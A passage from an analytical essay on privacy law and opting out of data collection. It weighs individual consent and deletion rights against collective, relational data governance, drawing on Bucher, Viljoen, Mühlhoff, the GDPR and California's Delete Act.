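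Karppi concludes that users of the tool end up "offside" rather than outside, in a position that Facebook's own rules define. Here he quotes the claim in Bucher's essay that "there is nothing to disconnect from in the digital world". The words "in the digital world", which her title omits, limit the claim considerably. Karppi also reports that she wants to find new ways of describing what it is to be with the outside, not to reject acts of disconnection completely. He himself thinks that an outside does exist, and that people can always disconnect *to* something. The tool is decent evidence that a company can offer a form of opting out while giving up little, but weaker evidence about opting out in general, because its users are still on Facebook.

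### What leaving still achieves

None of these studies followed people before and after they opted out, so the evidence that withdrawal helps is indirect. Much of it comes from the same research that seems to show withdrawal is hopeless. On Twitter, two-thirds of the predicted cities were wrong, and predictions were less accurate for people who had fewer friends sharing their contacts. Sarigol and colleagues write that isolated users face a lower risk of losing privacy than users who interact. A person can therefore make her profile less precise by leaving, and her friends can help by not sharing their contact lists.

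A person who withdraws also takes away the most direct evidence about herself. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) notes that large language models have made it easier to infer personal traits, and that these inferences can be surprisingly accurate given enough information about a person's behaviour. It deals with people's own posts on online forums, and someone who stops posting adds no more of them. Staying silent on one subject may not be enough, since *Social context in political stance detection* shows that indirect interactions on a platform can reveal the views of users who never state them. Leaving the platform would end those interactions too.

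The evidence best supports Natale and Treré's version of Bucher's claim, in which every disconnection is partial. Someone who resembles many others has almost nothing to disconnect from in the learned pattern, because it would be the same without her. But she has some influence over how detailed the records about her are and how firmly they are tied to her name. If the borrower can keep her changes of address from the lender, and from anyone who might pass them on, her score may be 0.10 instead of 0.80, even though the model hasn't changed.

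## What does the argument mean for rules based on individual choice?

A borrower who wants to keep her changes of address from a lender can turn to privacy law, but most of that law relies on her own decisions. Its main method is notice and consent, in which a company tells people how it will use their data and they agree or refuse. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, adds rights that people can use afterwards. They can ask a company to delete their data, or object when it claims a "legitimate interest" in using the data without their consent.

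In her abstract, Bucher addresses the scholarly debate about disconnection and privacy and proposes no law. Any lesson for regulators is an inference from her premises, though a short one, and she might not draw it herself. If learning systems work on relations among many people, one person's consent exposes others, and refusing may not protect them.

### Consent on behalf of others

A man who sends a saliva sample to a genetic testing company learns about his own ancestry and disease risks. He also gives away information about his parents, his sister and any children he may have later, though only he signs the consent form. Privacy of this kind is "networked", because it depends on what other people disclose. In *Networked privacy*, a study of teenagers on social media, boyd and Marwick argue that platforms let people share information about each other and so rule out individual control.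 If that is right, rules about collection will always let some information through. Regulators could instead govern how companies interpret and use data, for instance by letting people challenge what a company has inferred about them.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that consent would fail even if everyone read and understood the notices. Companies can't describe in advance uses they haven't discovered yet. And when a few people are willing to disclose something, they can expose everyone who resembles them, which Barocas and Nissenbaum call the "tyranny of the minority". In their example, analysts at the American retailer Target worked out what was distinctive about the purchases of customers on its baby shower registry, then searched for the same pattern among customers who had not told Target about a baby.

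A shop can build a predictive rule about its customers with data from few volunteers. Suppose 1,000 of its million customers agree to say whether they have some private trait, and 800 of them do. If those volunteers are typical, the share among all million is very probably between 77 and 83 percent, so the other 999,000 customers hide almost nothing about the group by refusing. But volunteers are often not typical. The rule may then fit the people who refused badly, and they may be harmed by its wrong predictions rather than its accurate ones.

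Anonymity, the other traditional safeguard, has a similar weakness. A company that can't match medical files to names may still learn from them which everyday facts are associated with an illness, then check its own customers for those facts. *You Still See Me* (2024) adds that techniques for protecting the people in a training set can sometimes help a model learn, and that its owner can then apply the model to people outside the set.

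However, Target still needed each woman's own purchase history to apply the rule to her, so the case shows less than it seems to. Like the borrower who hides her moves, someone who paid in cash and carried no loyalty card gave the shop no purchase history to match.

Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent but have it work as it does in medicine, where a patient signs a form only after experts have examined the treatment and judged its risks worthwhile. There are also some things a doctor may not ask her to sign. In data law, by contrast, almost any practice becomes permissible once people have agreed or the data is anonymous. They propose that society first decide which choices companies may ask people to make.

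### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) explains why better consent would leave some people out. Viljoen imagines that police photograph the tattoo of a detained man, Adam. A company uses the picture to build a tool that recognises gang tattoos, and an officer then detains Ben, who has the same tattoo. In this version, a stronger right to refuse would probably help both men, because Adam would refuse and the company would have no picture.

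She then changes one fact, making Adam a former gang member who regrets his past. He uploads the picture, labelled as a gang tattoo, to a website for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping it will help identify other members. Nobody has coerced or deceived him, and he approves of the result. Ben is in the same trouble as before, but none of Adam's rights can help him.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations. Ben's interest doesn't depend on whose picture the company used, since any picture of the same tattoo would have affected him the same way. The story is hypothetical, but Viljoen points out that American police already use tattoos to identify gang members and buy recognition tools from private firms.

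Viljoen applies the same criticism to two popular reforms. One would give people something like property in their data, so that companies have to pay for it, but paying Adam for his data does nothing for Ben. The other would strengthen each person's control over her data as a matter of dignity. Viljoen imagines Amy, who wants to keep an early pregnancy private. It makes little difference to Amy whether an employer buys the information from her fertility app or pays another firm to infer it with 95 percent confidence from data about women like her. To protect her fully, the law might have to restrict all data on early pregnancy, including data that other women want to share with an app. Their interests conflict with Amy's, so somebody has to decide between them.

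Viljoen proposes relational data governance, rules that treat data as a matter of relations between people and not only of individual choice. She wants democratic institutions to judge data practices by whether they create or deepen inequality. Unlike being-with alone, equality gives her a reason to approve of a hospital's system and condemn a police state's.

The institutions could include public trusts, expanded libraries and statistical agencies, or collectives of workers who gather evidence of wage theft. But Viljoen warns that private data trusts, which pool people's rights and bargain on their behalf, generally represent only those who supplied the data. Such a trust would represent Adam but not Ben. She also accepts that providing housing, healthcare or clean water fairly will require some compulsory data collection. Her theory therefore counts against a general right to opt out, which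 may surprise readers of the literature on disconnection.

### Rules for the model

Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, looks for a remedy within data protection law. He argues that a company violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. An employer that rejects an applicant because a model predicts depression has wronged her whether or not she ever becomes depressed.

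Mühlhoff disagrees on this point with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who propose a "right to reasonable inferences". He objects that such a right would protect people only from bad predictions, when an insurer can do as much harm with good ones. He also doubts that even a well-supported prediction justifies treating a person as if it were already true of her. A lender that knows 80 percent of frequent movers default is still guessing about the next one. But if it were always wrong to act on such guesses, insurance would be impossible, so his principle needs to specify which unequal treatment is unacceptable.

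Mühlhoff criticizes the GDPR because it protects personal data but not anonymous data. He reports that a company can even satisfy a deletion request by anonymizing the record, and can then train a model on what remains and sell the model. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) had already described this gap, in which people had no data protection rights over a model after a company built it and before anyone decided how to use it.

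Mühlhoff makes four proposals:

- The law should treat inferred information like recorded information. California's privacy law already counts inferences that a business uses to profile a consumer as personal information.
- Limits on purpose should apply to anonymous data and trained models. Legislators could list acceptable purposes, such as health research and spam filtering, and a regulator might have to approve a model before anyone builds it.
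- Consent should no longer be enough to justify using data to train predictive models.
- Affected groups should have collective rights to inspect, correct or delete a model, backed by regulators and class actions.

The second proposal would extend to models a rule that the GDPR already applies to personal data. A company must collect such data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it in a way that conflicts with that purpose. As *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains, the rule fits awkwardly with machine learning, which looks for patterns that nobody anticipated, but the EU made a political choice to keep it. If the rule covered models, it might have stopped the tattoo website's new owner from turning a hobbyists' gallery into a police tool. Ben would benefit even if he didn't know the gallery existed.

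The third proposal is harder to accept in full. Mühlhoff suggests limiting consent to cases that affect only the person consenting. Hardly any case qualifies, since a photograph, a shopping list and a DNA sample all reveal something about other people. Taken literally, the rule would stop a woman from sharing her data with a fertility app until some authority had approved the app's purposes. That may be right for an app that sells predictions to employers, but it is a heavy burden for one that only tells her when she is likely to ovulate.

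### The missing exit from digital health

In *Paradoxes of Digital Disengagement*, Kuntsman and Miyake (2022) describe in detail what opting out involves in practice. In 2018 and 2019, they and the digital health analyst Sam Martin studied a selection of health apps that appeared to be approved by Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS ran an online library of what it called trusted digital tools, which listed 43 apps in summer 2018. Only a few had the full NHS badge, and most had no badge at all. Developers could get an app into the library by completing a five-step online application, whatever answers they gave.

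In May 2018 the NHS also launched a national opt-out that let patients stop it from using their confidential information for research and planning. To opt out, patients had to click through several pages and, in some cases, download and email forms. Kuntsman and Miyake could not tell from the library whether the opt-out applied to the apps, many of which belonged to private companies.

The apps' own opt-outs varied in quality. Some let users refuse only marketing messages, and others charged a fee to review or delete data. Some stopped collecting data when a user left but kept what they already had. An app with a thirty-day cooling-off period might keep collecting data until the period ended. Other companies could keep data they had already received, and Kuntsman and Miyake call such leftover data "data ghosts".

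They found the NHS contact-tracing app of September 2020 much clearer. It explained why it needed each piece of information and made deletion fairly easy. But switching off contact tracing in the app left the phone's location and Bluetooth on, and other software could still use them.

Kuntsman and Miyake conclude that individual data rights are not enough and that opting out should be a matter of collective "data justice", which includes the freedom not to become part of a commercial database. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the faults they describe are failures to honour an individual's choice, and stronger individual rights could fix them. A law could require one visible exit button, free deletion, and a duty to pass the request on to every company that received the data. These measures would not solve Bucher's deeper problem, which is that predictions about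 people who leave can be learned from everyone who stayed.

In the podcast published with *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, Kuntsman calls the GDPR very strong and says it made a difference, but repeats that individual rights fall short. Kuntsman and Miyake discuss digital self-defence there as an alternative. In his commentary, Karppi finds a tension in this idea and asks whether it puts the burden back on individuals, who have very unequal means of defending themselves.

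### Two kinds of opt-out

Objecting to AI training removes a person's records from a model's training data, but it doesn't hide the facts someone would need to apply the model to her. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that the GDPR contains no explicit right to opt out of AI training, though people can object under Article 21 when a company relies on legitimate interest. Another GDPR article restricts fully automated decisions, but training a model isn't in itself a decision about anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

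As with the lender's model, an unconditional right would be a real gain for people with unusual records but do very little for most others. The proposal would also leave people's data in unless they opted out, so companies could expect to keep most of it.

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, does more to hide the facts about a person that a model needs. It lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which are businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. Californian law counts inferences as personal information, so deletion should also cover many of the brokers' guesses.

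The Act has large gaps. It doesn't cover a shop's records of its own customers or a model that a company has already trained. It also exempts credit bureaus to the extent that federal credit-reporting law covers them, so our borrower probably couldn't use it to hide her addresses from a lender. Still, the Act suggests that Bucher's premises are a much stronger objection to some individual rights than to others.

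### In defence of individual rights

People who refuse are often in a minority, and collective bodies can outvote them. Mühlhoff admits in a note that a community-run data cooperative could train models that others then use to discriminate against minorities. A government that tracks its Uyghur citizens also claims to act for the community. Such tracking would fail Viljoen's standard of equality, but the standard protects people only if those in charge apply it. Anyone who shares Nancy's distrust of communities that speak with one voice should want members to have some protection against the community.

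Viljoen would keep some individual rights. Under her democratic institutions, people could still object to being singled out from data meant to describe a whole population, and they would have rights over biometric identifiers such as fingerprints.

Individual rights can also produce collective results through the courts. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which had taken more than three billion faceprints from online images without asking the people in them. Viljoen cites the complaint as a standard privacy argument because it appeals to each person's control over her own biometric data. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop selling most private companies in the United States access to its faceprint database. The settlement protected millions of people who had never heard of the case. Mühlhoff is right that individuals struggle to discover and prove that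 a prediction has harmed them, but this is a reason to give them better access to evidence and let them sue together.

People can also exercise their rights together outside court. Tools like California's make it easier to organise a data strike, in which many people use their right to delete their data to apply collective pressure.

### Combining them

The two approaches conflict less if they govern different stages. A public body should probably decide whether a company may build a model that predicts pregnancy, and whom it may sell the model to, because those decisions affect everyone the model could describe. A particular woman should mostly decide for herself whether she wants the prediction made about her. This is close to the medical arrangement that Barocas and Nissenbaum admire, and it fits Mühlhoff's definition, which still refers to what a person knows and wants.

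Even the second choice depends partly on what other people choose. If every borrower with a good record agrees to be scored, the lender may treat a refusal as a bad sign. The law would then have to protect the individual right to refuse with a collective rule that forbids lenders from penalising people who use it.

The approaches conflict when a public service needs nearly everyone's data. A health service that plans clinics from patient records loses little if a few people scattered across the country opt out. But if most patients in one poor district opt out, perhaps because they have good reason to distrust the authorities, the service's records will understate how ill that district is, and neighbours who stayed in may end up with too few doctors. Viljoen would allow a democratic body to make the collection compulsory, while a defender of individual rights would tell the service to earn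 those patients' trust first.
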